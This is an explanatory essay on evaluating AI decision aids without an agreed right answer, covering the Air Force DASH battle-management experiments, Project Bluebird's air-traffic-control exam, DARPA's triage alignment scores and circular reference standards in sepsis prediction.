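A trial team cannot compare a wargame with a war that has not happened, but it can test parts of the model against measurements, such as a missile's range. It can also replay a past battle, although the designers know who won and can adjust the model until it produces that result. A third option is to vary the doubtful assumptions. For example, the decoy plan is better than the conventional attack if the enemy switches on its radars more than about 53% of the time. A commander can use that figure without knowing what the enemy will do, but it is a weaker claim than saying the plan is valid.

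The people in a war are harder to model than the equipment. Goerger, Darken and McGinnis (2004), in *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models*, explain that the established methods for checking physical models do not suit models of human behaviour, which depends on too many interacting factors. In *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026), Eliahu Niewood, who directs the US Air Force's studies and analysis division, says that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate", even for the American side. China is harder still to simulate, because it has not recently fought a major regional war that the United States could observe.

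Niewood hopes that AI can help by imitating commanders and operators. In November 2025 the Air Force asked companies for wargaming systems in which AI agents represent every entity and react on their own, and Niewood said it plans to use the same planning tools for both sides. AI opponents would allow many more games, and they might try moves that American officers playing the enemy would not think of. But an AI would have no more evidence than a person has about how Chinese commanders would fight a modern war. A tool that plans for both sides may also fail to attack the weak points in its own plan. The plan's score would then show only that it beats an enemy that plans the same way, and Niewood warns that adversaries "may think differently than we do".

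The remaining check, called face validation, is to ask experts whether the simulation looks reasonable. The simulator's credibility then depends on a panel, which has many of the same problems as panels in medicine.

### 182 officers and some simulated soldiers

Goerger and colleagues tested face validation on 182 US infantry officers, lieutenants and captains with experience of urban warfare. The officers watched a computer display of soldiers attacking and defending a 28-building village modelled on an Army training site. They filled in worksheets, with a total of 159 questions, adapted from the Army's forms for evaluating real infantry. The researchers told some officers that the display showed real soldiers and others that it showed a simulation.

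The researchers found at least one of four biases in the answers of 97 officers (53%). They defined each bias by a pattern in the answers, and some officers showed more than one.

| Bias | Pattern in the officer's answers | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The overall grade did not fit the officer's own grades for the parts | 55 (30%) |
| Anchoring | The officer stuck to an early verdict whatever came later | 30 (16%) |
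| Performance | The officer gave no definite verdict on a fifth or more of the questions | 23 (13%) |
| Contrast | The officer turned against an early opinion and ignored the evidence for it | 5 (3%) |

Not all of these patterns show poor judgement. One officer gave a definite verdict on only 16 of the 159 questions because he felt the simulation gave too little information to judge the rest. He may have been right, but the study counted him as biased. An officer whose overall grade was lower than his grades for the parts may have thought that one unguarded doorway outweighed ten things done well. The 53% therefore probably overstates the bias, but it shows that officers with similar training used the same forms in very different ways.

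The rating scale also affected whether the same soldiers passed. Some officers could only pass or fail them, while others used one of two graded scales. The researchers converted all the answers to a range from 0 to 1, where anything below 0.5 was a failing grade. Among officers who had heard one account of what they were watching, the average grade for the soldiers' individual skills was 0.92 on the pass-or-fail scale, 0.58 on one graded scale and 0.48 on the other. Among those who had heard the other account, the averages on the same three scales were 0.82, 0.67 and 0.62.

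Part of this difference comes from the scales. An officer who thinks the soldiers were only just good enough gives them a 1 on a pass-or-fail scale, but perhaps 0.6 on a graded one. A high pass rate therefore shows only that most of the performance was good enough to pass. Chance may also explain some of the difference, since each group had only 24 to 39 officers.

When the researchers left out the 97 officers with signs of bias, the failing average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, though only seven officers remained in that group. Almost all the other averages rose too. Removing "biased" graders can change a trial's result, so the trial team should decide how to identify them before it sees the scores. Goerger and colleagues also recommend describing in words what each grade means, and training graders with examples of poor, fair and excellent performance.

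### The first two DASH experiments

The Air Force ran three DASH experiments in 2025, all in Las Vegas. Each lasted two weeks and dealt with one step in battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. Software teams built tools for that step, and military crews tried them in a simulated battle.

In DASH 1, in April, crews worked out what could be done about something on the map, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, they worked first without the tools and then with them, on similar but not identical scenarios. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team behind the experiment, reported that crews with the tools decided seven times as fast, that the tools produced three times as many valid solutions, and that the machines' errors were "on par with human error".

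Changing the scenarios stopped the crews from repeating remembered answers, but the second set may have been easier, and the crews had some practice by then. A final run without the tools would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

DASH 2, in July, was about choosing weapons for targets. The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and reported that the machines produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams.

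Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that led the experiment, was more cautious. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Claude said the machines produced 10 plans in about eight seconds and the human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but added that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day, an example Claude gave in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

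Both accounts can be true, because the human plans may have failed just as often. But the same error rate matters more when a machine produces more plans. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, which is about 300 per problem. If 70% of a tool's solutions are valid, as one company's were at DASH 2, a battle manager gets about 90 invalid ones for each problem. If a human crew offers three plans with the same error rate, about one will be invalid. Subtle errors are also harder to catch among 300 solutions than among three.

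An average over all the solutions may not be what matters to the user, either. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes tools that ranked their suggestions, and a busy battle manager will probably look only at the first few. The 90 bad solutions do little harm if they are at the bottom of the list, but if the top suggestion is often bad, the tool is worse than its average score would lead a reader to believe. Many of the 300 may also be almost the same plan with one aircraft swapped for an identical one, so one mistake about the weather could spoil dozens of them.

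It is not clear how anyone graded so many solutions. At one minute each, the 12,000 from those two companies would take a single expert 200 hours. The graders may have checked only a sample or the top suggestions, or software may have done the checking. If software did, a solution with an error it was not built to recognise, such as using an infrared weapon in cloud, would have counted as valid.

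The human baseline also had weaknesses. Several battle managers told DefenseScoop that the scenario's Army, Navy, space and cyber weapons were challenging, and Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The accuracy described as "on par with human performance" was therefore measured against people working partly outside their own field.

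### 97% against 48%

For DASH 3, in September, six companies and a military software team built tools that drew up whole courses of action. The crews came from the United States, Canada and Britain. In the experiment, 97% of the best tool's plans counted as viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans. People took around 19 minutes to produce their plans, while the tools took less than a minute.

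Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team that led the experiment, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the crews problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. They allowed one hour and kept the crews under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to work with unfamiliar substitutes for the real networks and data, which are classified.

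Inexperience is probably only part of the explanation, since Ohlund says in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* that the operators included both senior and junior people.

Both sides received about 20 pages of documents in advance, including spreadsheets of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. People forgot or misremembered some of this during the experiment, while the best software retained all of it. The company behind the 97% tool had also reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. The tool's planning time of under a minute presumably excludes this work. To compare the quality of the plans fairly, the organisers could have given the human crews the reworked spreadsheets too.

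Despite these caveats, DASH 3 is some evidence that software could help officers in a real war, who will also face unfamiliar problems under stress. It is much weaker evidence about experienced planners working on familiar kinds of problems with their own data.

The 97% was also the best result among seven teams, while the 48% appears to cover all the human plans. Suppose seven tools each produce valid plans 80% of the time, and graders judge 20 plans from each. The highest of the seven scores will average about 91% by luck alone. Luck cannot explain most of the gap in DASH 3, but the other six scores would show what a buyer could expect from a typical tool, and the Air Force did not include them in its account.

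### Who judged the plans

The Air Force has published very little about how it arrived at the two percentages.

| Question | What the Air Force has said publicly about DASH 3 |
|---|---|
| Who judged the plans? | Nothing beyond the fact that it evaluated them itself |
| By what criteria? | "Viability and tactical validity", with no definition |
| How many plans did they judge? | No figure |
| Did they know which plans came from machines? | Nothing |

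In their invitation to companies, posted on the procurement site BidNet Direct, the organisers said they would assess the software on the speed, correctness and completeness of the decisions made with it, and on the user's experience. They would also count how many chances to make a decision the crew had recognised or missed. Further details of the experiment went to the bidders.

Joint Base San Antonio reports that battle managers and operators examined each team's solutions over the last two days of an earlier sprint on the same planning task. DASH 3 may have used a similar expert panel, or it may have counted a plan as valid if it succeeded in the simulator, a computer model that would fail in different ways from a panel.

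If 97% and 48% are rounded shares of plans that passed, the graders must have judged at least 29 plans from the best tool and 21 from people. Even with so few plans, the gap would be too large to put down to chance if the plans were independent of one another. They may not have been, because a tool can write hundreds of plans for a single problem. A thousand good plans for only three problems would be weak evidence of how well the tool would handle a new one.

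The missing criteria matter most. If a plan must pass all ten checks on things like fuel, range and timing, a crew that gets each check right 93% of the time will pass with only 48% of its plans. Software that gets each one right 99.7% of the time will pass with 97%. The difference in the headline figures would then come from small slips, some of which another officer might correct in a minute. That difference would show that the software is better at keeping track of details, which is useful, but not that its tactics are better.

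If the graders used their own judgement of what was tactically sound, the 97% would be more impressive, but it would be more important to know who they were and whether they knew which plans came from machines. Experts may also disagree about tactics, as they do about treatments. (DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up its In the Moment programme to study decisions with no agreed right answer.)

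It is also unclear whether the graders would have caught the kind of error Claude described after DASH 2. Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus of DASH 3, but SIGNAL Media, citing the commander of the host squadron, called weather data a key focus. The examples of white carding in the official account are closed airfields and delays, and a crew could deal with both and still send an infrared weapon into cloud.

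In the same account, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point. Nguyen may have been using one of the weaker tools, but a plan can also be judged viable and still need a fair amount of work. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The experiments continued in 2026 without settling these questions. In May the Air Force combined the three planning steps in an event called MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes operators who served as "expert evaluators" of the tools they were using, with the developers sitting directly behind them. This arrangement is good for improving software quickly, but it is a poor way to grade the tools because the evaluators helped shape them and knew whose work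 they were judging.

In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund reported faster decisions and said the analysis was still under way, but gave no validity rate. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covers findings on operators' workload from the next event and gives no accuracy figure either.

### An exam for air traffic control software

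Project Bluebird in Britain has published much more about its graders. NATS, a company that provides air traffic control and trains controllers, runs the project with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. The project's AI agents direct simulated aircraft themselves, so they are not strictly decision aids, but the same kind of exam could grade advice to a controller.

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, adapted the assessment NATS uses in its five-month basic course for trainees. The agents can practise on about 30 exercises. They then control traffic in three half-hour exercises from a set the project keeps hidden, as the college does for human trainees. An instructor watches each run, grades several skills on a four-point scale and explains the grades in writing. A certified assessor reads the three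 reports together and decides whether each skill is satisfactory. The agent passes only if every skill is satisfactory. The exam leaves out radio communication and "human factors", which include a trainee's attitude and resilience.

Before relying on these grades, the researchers checked whether instructors agreed with one another. They mixed recordings of human trainees and AI agents, and at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs. The average correlation between two instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Instructors were about as consistent when scoring machines as when scoring people. Their agreement was far from perfect, but readers can at least take that into account when interpreting the results.

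The team also checked the simulator by feeding it the instructions that trainees had given in the college's own simulators and comparing the aircraft's paths. For at least 92% of the aircraft in each exercise, the paths differed by amounts that instructors thought unlikely to create or remove a conflict, and the team checked the others by hand. This shows that the project had reproduced the exam faithfully, but not how well either simulator matches real traffic. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) presents the exam as a complement to tests on real traffic data.

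The project tested two agents. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for efficient routes.

| Agent and date of test | Skills the assessor found satisfactory | Skills that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

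The developers used the assessors' comments to improve Hawk between the two rounds. One comment was that some aircraft had left the area at the wrong height. If the second round used the same three exercises as the first, some of the improvement may not carry over to new exercises.

The safety grades show that expert graders can catch risks that a count of rule violations would miss. Aircraft in the exam must stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Neither agent broke this rule, so a program that counted violations would have given both full marks. But controllers learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the wind changes, a pilot responds slowly or no further instruction follows. The assessor found six cases in which Hawk had not done this, and one unsafe instruction. Hawk's aircraft had stayed apart partly because nothing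 unexpected happened. Three half-hour runs are much too short for such risks to show up as accidents, so the instructors judged the decisions instead of the results.

The same method may be unfair to an agent that finds a better way to do the job. Falcon scored lower than Hawk on controlling technique. Carvell and colleagues explain that Falcon tends to look for highly optimised routes instead of the orderly, repeatable methods that trainees learn. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), which describes another agent from the project, lists "human-likeness" among the qualities that instructors are to review.

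Familiar methods are valuable because a human controller may have to take over halfway through and needs to understand what the agent was doing. But an exam that rewards resemblance to people doesn't show whether an unfamiliar method is an unsafe shortcut or a real improvement. The project could find out by running Falcon's routes and the taught ones through the simulator many times, with changing winds and slow pilots, and counting how often aircraft came too close to each other.

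## What can be measured when there is no agreed right answer?

A medic reaches two soldiers with equally serious wounds, one from her own unit and one from another, and can treat only one at a time. Other experienced medics may agree with her about every medical fact and still disagree about whom to treat first. Putting them on an expert panel would not produce a right answer, because they value different things.

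DARPA's In the Moment programme studies decisions with no agreed right answer, starting with battlefield triage. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), programme manager Matt Turek explains that conventional evaluation needs people to agree on the right outcome, and in combat they often don't. The programme therefore scores a system on how closely its choices resemble those of a particular person. It then tests whether people are more willing to hand decisions to a system that chooses as they would.

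### How the programme scores a system

Researchers begin by measuring a person's attributes, meaning the priorities that show up in hard choices. McVay, de Visser and colleagues used four attributes in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*.

| Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far the person favours patients who were not to blame for the situation |
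| Affiliation focus | How far the person favours patients from their own military unit |
| Personal safety | How far the person puts their own safety first when in danger |
| Search or stay | How far the person looks for more casualties instead of treating those already found |

Participants respond to short scenarios, called probes, that each force a choice on one of these attributes. A medic scores high on affiliation focus if she usually treats members of her own unit first.

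The developers then set the system to a target profile, such as that medic's four scores. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes one contractor's method, in which a language model rates each option on each attribute and a formula picks the option whose ratings are closest to the target. If the developers change the target, the same model imitates a different person.

The alignment score compares the system's choices with the person's. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, explain how they calculated it in the programme's earlier studies. Few people follow a rule every time, so they treated each person's answers as a probability distribution and measured its distance from the system's distribution with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

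divergence = H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2

P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average, and H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is. When entropy is measured in bits, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

Suppose a medic favours her own unit in 80% of probes. A system that also does so in 80% has a divergence of 0, one that tosses a coin has 0.07, and one that favours her unit in only 20% has 0.28. In this simplified version, even the system with a divergence of 0 might disagree with her in four cases out of ten, because it could favour her unit in different cases than she does.

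In the last step, participants read the decisions of several anonymous decision-makers without knowing which are machines. They rate how much they trust each decision-maker and say whether they would delegate similar decisions to it.

### Why the best surgeon would score 50%

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, an early study from the programme, shows how far an alignment score can be from accuracy in the usual sense. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) assembled 62 triage scenarios on six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and sticking to protocol. The cognitive scientist who wrote each scenario labelled the choices as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. A system counted as correct if it picked the choice whose label matched its target.

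Without a target, a Llama 2 model matched the choices that fit a high target 49.4% of the time and those that fit a low target 50.6%. When the researchers told it which attribute to express and combined several of its answers, it reached 83.0% and 86.4%. The first two figures had to add up to 100%, because every choice that matches a high target misses a low one. A trauma surgeon who answered every scenario according to her own judgement would also average 50%, however skilled she was. The score measures how well a system follows instructions about priorities, which is a useful ability, but not whether those priorities are good.

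### What the medics preferred

In the first proper test of whether alignment is linked to trust, Cohn and colleagues found no significant relationship among 32 participants, who included military medics, emergency physicians and nurses. They had estimated that an accurate profile would need 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario, but used only about 12 per attribute.

For the next study, the researchers added injury-severity scores to make the trade-offs clearer. Alignment now predicted trust for one attribute, the priority a person gives to saving as many lives as possible, but not for the other, which concerned patients' later quality of life. The researchers then developed a new way to score the attributes, based on how a larger group had answered the same probes. When they rescored the same data, alignment predicted trust for both.

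The new method may well be better, since it replaced fixed scores that experts had assigned to each answer. But researchers who try a second scoring method after a disappointing result are more likely to find a relationship by chance, so the finding needed to be tested on new participants.

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and analysed results from 64. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the system matched a participant on one attribute and 0.23 when it matched on several. Both correlations were statistically significant, but alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between an aligned system and a baseline with no target, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

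The same group of people can show a weak correlation in their trust ratings and a strong preference in their choices. Some people give consistently high ratings and others give consistently low ones, which weakens the correlation. A forced choice removes that difference, and a medic who trusts one system only slightly more than another can still pick it every time.

But a forced choice leaves out the option of delegating to neither system, so the 85% doesn't show that medics would hand over 85% of their decisions, or any of them. Kitware has described the target for the programme's second phase in two ways. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes it as raising the preference for aligned systems over baseline ones from 60% to 85%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI by the same amount, which would be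 a much bigger achievement.

It is also uncertain how stable the profiles are. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) cites decades of research in which even experts did not settle on one consistent set of preferences. Cohn and colleagues assume that the underlying attribute stays the same when behaviour changes, for example when a medic who wants to save the most lives turns to the worst casualties after treating the others. This assumption is plausible but hard to disprove. McVay and colleagues offer some support for it, finding that the profiles also predicted how participants treated and evacuated casualties in virtual reality.

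British medics took part in similar trials in October 2025 and learned only afterwards that they had been judging AI. Dstl, the British defence laboratory that ran the trials, gives no results in its account, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*.

### Trusting a system that shares your mistakes

People can trust advice because it agrees with them, even if they have no way of knowing whether it is right. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians with no medical training. Participants trusted a decision-maker more when it made the same choice they did, with a correlation of 0.15 in one sample and 0.22 in the other. The correlation among McVay's medics was about the same.

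The two studies differed too much to compare closely, but the civilians' trust could hardly have come from medical knowledge. If a medic wrongly believes that casualties who can still talk are never in danger, she will probably trust a system that makes the same mistake, and the shared mistake would raise the system's alignment score.

DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide* describes the agency's ambition as AI that "we're willing to trust" and would not be foolish to trust. Asking people whether they would delegate decisions to an AI tests only their willingness to trust it.

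The programme aims for alignment on top of competence, which McVay and colleagues summarise as "AI beyond competence, aligned to expert decision makers". Hu and colleagues offered only plausible choices in their scenarios, so that a system could express a priority without making an obvious medical error. This is a reasonable way to study priorities, but somebody still has to test competence separately, on cases that allow such errors. The results McVay and colleagues report are about alignment, trust and delegation. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, contrasts the programme's focus on human attributes with the AI field's usual attention to measures such as error rates.

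Competence can matter more than shared priorities, even by the user's own standards. Suppose 10 of every 100 triage decisions depend on the medic's priorities. One system shares all her priorities but misjudges injuries in 20 decisions. Another differs from her on all 10 decisions that depend on priorities but misjudges injuries in only five. She would object to 20 of the first system's decisions and at most 15 of the second's. If the errors are equally bad, she should delegate to the second system. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for delegation in a specific context, though delegating every kind of problem would require nearly perfect alignment.

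### Alignment in cyber defence

The programme's second phase began in April 2025 and extended the method to computer security, where performance is easier to measure. Shutting down an infected server protects its data but cuts off its users, and which matters more depends on the organisation.

In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) tested agents that defend a simulated network. An operator chooses a priority, such as keeping data confidential, and sets its weight relative to the agent's usual goal of limiting the attacker's progress. The alignment score is the share of steps at which the agent's action suits that priority.

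With full weight on the priority, the agents scored nearly 1.0 but did worse at their ordinary goal. This was partly because the researchers had excluded the servers that mattered for the chosen priorities from the ordinary performance measure, so defending those servers did not improve an agent's score on that measure.

More surprisingly, agents that had learned the priority during training had a lower alignment score on the smallest network of 16 computers, about 0.91, but often suffered the least damage to the servers they were supposed to protect. (On the largest networks, they went back to nearly ignoring the priority.) The score counted how often an agent took the kind of action that protects data, but an agent could do so at every step and still lose more data than another agent. Mujtaba and colleagues could see the difference because they also measured the damage, and a triage study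 that measures only alignment and trust would not show it.

### Which priorities a system may copy

Someone has to decide which priorities a system is allowed to have before anyone can compute an alignment score. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. A language model with no target chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries. When the researchers set the same model to reward moral merit, it chose to treat the other person first, which counted as a success.

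Hu and colleagues also included low fairness as a target, which can mean favouring friends, people of high status or members of one's own group. Researchers have good reasons to build such a system, such as finding out whether people trust it. But when real soldiers are wounded, the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. A medic who favours her own unit may be sincere, and a system that copies her may get a perfect alignment score, but neither fact makes the favouritism permissible.

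DARPA brought in advisers on ethics and law from the University of Maryland and the Institute for Defense Analyses, according to its *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). They have to judge which attributes to allow on grounds other than the score.

### When the values are the patient's own

Copying a person's priorities is easier to defend when that person will live with the result. In triage, the medic's values affect somebody else, but many treatment choices depend on the patient's own values.

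Such a choice can have a right answer once the patient has stated her values. In the earlier example, the operation would end the patient's career but was more likely than the drug to save her life. It was the better choice only if she valued life without work at more than about 0.89 of life with work, so it is right for a patient who puts that value at 0.95 and wrong for one who puts it at 0.7.

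A trial team could give an aid two copies of the same chart that differ only in how much the patient values work. An aid that recommends the operation both times has ignored one patient's values. The team can detect this failure without deciding how much anybody should value work. The test assumes that patients can give a stable number for how much they value work, which they may never have considered before.

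McVay and colleagues suggest that their method could support patient advocates, who would bring a patient's way of life and priorities into medical decisions. The patient's trust would then matter rather than the doctor's, and it may be harder to win. In *Patients' Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, a European survey on life-threatening heart disease, patients largely rejected letting algorithms decide who should get an implanted defibrillator.

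### Accepting more than one answer

A trial team can also accept several answers and penalise only clear errors. Turek took a similar idea from medical imaging, where radiologists often disagree about the exact edge of an organ. Researchers compare an algorithm's outline with the range of outlines experts drew, and count it as comparable to human performance if it falls within that range.

Taking the midpoint between experts' answers works less well for decisions than for outlines. An outline halfway between two experts' outlines is probably reasonable, but a medic who divides her time equally between two dying soldiers may lose both. For decisions, the team needs a list of acceptable options.

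Suppose six of ten experts would treat soldier A first, three would treat soldier B, and one would leave both to search for more casualties. Under a majority vote, only A would count as correct, but a rule that accepts any option with at least two votes would also allow B.

The minimum number of expert votes needed for an option to count as acceptable matters a great deal. If each expert independently has a 2% chance of choosing a particular unsafe option by mistake, a one-vote rule will approve that option in 18% of cases with a panel of ten and 87% with a panel of 100. Requiring two votes from a panel of ten brings this below 2%, but it also rejects a good idea that only one expert had.

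Accepting several answers makes it harder to tell good systems apart, because all of them may pass nearly every case. It can also hide favoritism that shows only across many cases. Suppose that in each of 100 cases, the experts split evenly between treating a soldier from their own unit and treating one from another. A system that always chose the soldier from its own unit would pass all 100, even if no expert favored their own unit nearly that often.

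An attribute profile would reveal this favouritism. A trial team could therefore use the list of acceptable options to catch clear errors, then publish the system's profile to show how it chooses among those options. The profile would be useful even without an agreed target for it to match.

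## When does the standard depend on the system it is meant to test?

A reference standard is circular when it depends on the system under test, or on the people or data that produced the system. If the standard and the system share an error, the error is scored as correct. A circular standard can therefore make a system seem better than it is, and readers can't detect the problem from the score.

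A trial can be circular in four ways. The standard may record behaviour that the system has access to, such as doctors' orders. The graders may have seen the system's answers. The system may be graded by the same experts, or against the same guidelines, that were used to develop it. The judge may be a language model closely related to the system.

### Sepsis alerts and doctors' suspicions

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk several times an hour. A high risk score sets off an alert, which in effect advises staff to check the patient for sepsis.

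Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Its AUROC, the probability that it scored a patient with sepsis above one without, was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5. According to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* in Healthcare IT News, the researchers called this "substantially worse" than Epic had reported.

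Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap. The Michigan team used criteria from US health agencies, while NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, describes Epic's definition as based on sepsis-related treatment and care. The model's inputs also included antibiotics. Under Epic's definition, the model could therefore be scored as correct for detecting that a doctor had begun treating sepsis.

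In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined how much the model depended on such clues by scoring its predictions for 77,582 hospital stays with three different cut-off times.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
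| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics. These orders enter the record and can raise the score from Epic's sepsis model, so an alert may add nothing to what the doctor already suspects. In one study, at least one sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria in 85% of the stays with sepsis. When predictions made after such signs were excluded, the model did no better than guessing. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suggests in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

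Copying doctors probably explains only part of the fall in the Epic model's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47, because the model also has less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and medical history but no doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. More than half of the Epic model's drop might therefore have happened without any copying.

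The scoring method may also have understated the model's performance. It used the highest score from each stay before the cut-off. Patients without sepsis apparently had their whole stay, typically three or four days, to reach a high score, while half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours. That could explain a result slightly below 0.5.

Epic's second version seems to have largely fixed the problem. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act.

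But the label still depends on what doctors do. The 2026 test used Sepsis-3, an international definition, and counted an infection as suspected if doctors ordered a culture together with antibiotics. Suppose the model warns about a woman whose infection her doctors miss, and she dies without a culture or antibiotics. She is recorded as a patient without sepsis, and the warning counts as a false alarm, even though this is the kind of case where the model could have helped most. Changing the cut-off time cannot solve this, because such cases are never labelled as sepsis.

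The labelled start of sepsis may also be too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model can therefore detect sepsis several hours before the labelled start and still be slower than a doctor. The real difference could be smaller, though, because clinicians answering a survey about sepsis may spot it sooner than they would on a busy ward.

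### Graders who have seen the answer

An expert who reads the AI's answer before labelling a case may repeat its mistake. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, cite a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. Experts who label test images do much the same work as those radiologists, although the radiologists were not setting a reference standard.

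An invented trial shows what this could do to a score. A system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Three experts vote on the correct answers, and each is right 80% of the time when working alone. If they see the system's answer first, each is right 95% of the time when the system is right, but only 40% when it is wrong.

| | Experts vote without seeing the system's answers | Experts see the system's answers first |
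|---|---|---|
| System's score | 74% | 92% |
| System's 20 mistakes that the panel marks as correct | 2 | 13 |

The panel that worked alone scores the system somewhat too low because of its own random mistakes. The other panel scores it 12 points too high and approves most of its errors. Its members would also agree with each other more often, so the usual reliability checks would make the worse standard look better.

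Alerts in a working hospital can bias the standard even when nobody labels cases by hand. If an alert leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose kidneys are failing for a reason other than sepsis, that patient may then meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, since staff received the second version's alerts throughout the test.

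They offer as reassurance that the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch to the new version, and that all the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. But a steady rate does not rule out a change in which patients received the label, and the old alerts may have been influencing orders for years.

Better evidence comes from a silent test, in which the model runs but nobody sees its scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The model's second version had an AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3, in the same range as with live alerts. The live-alert results came from different hospitals, but the similarity suggests that contamination didn't account for much of the model's performance.

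Experts who write the standard can commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, three specialists recommended a treatment for each case before rating the aid's advice. MYCIN's graders had similar instructions but could look ahead at its advice.

Showing experts the system's answer eventually can be useful, because it may point to a detail they all overlooked. A trial team can record the experts' independent answers, show them the system's, and then record any changes and the reasons for them. Publishing the system's scores against both sets of answers would let readers see how much the system had influenced the standard used to test it.

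### When the teacher also grades

A system that learns from one group's decisions will tend to repeat that group's errors, and if the same group grades the system, it is unlikely to mark those errors wrong. The first people to grade MYCIN's advice worked at the university that built it, and Watson for Oncology learned from a single New York hospital.

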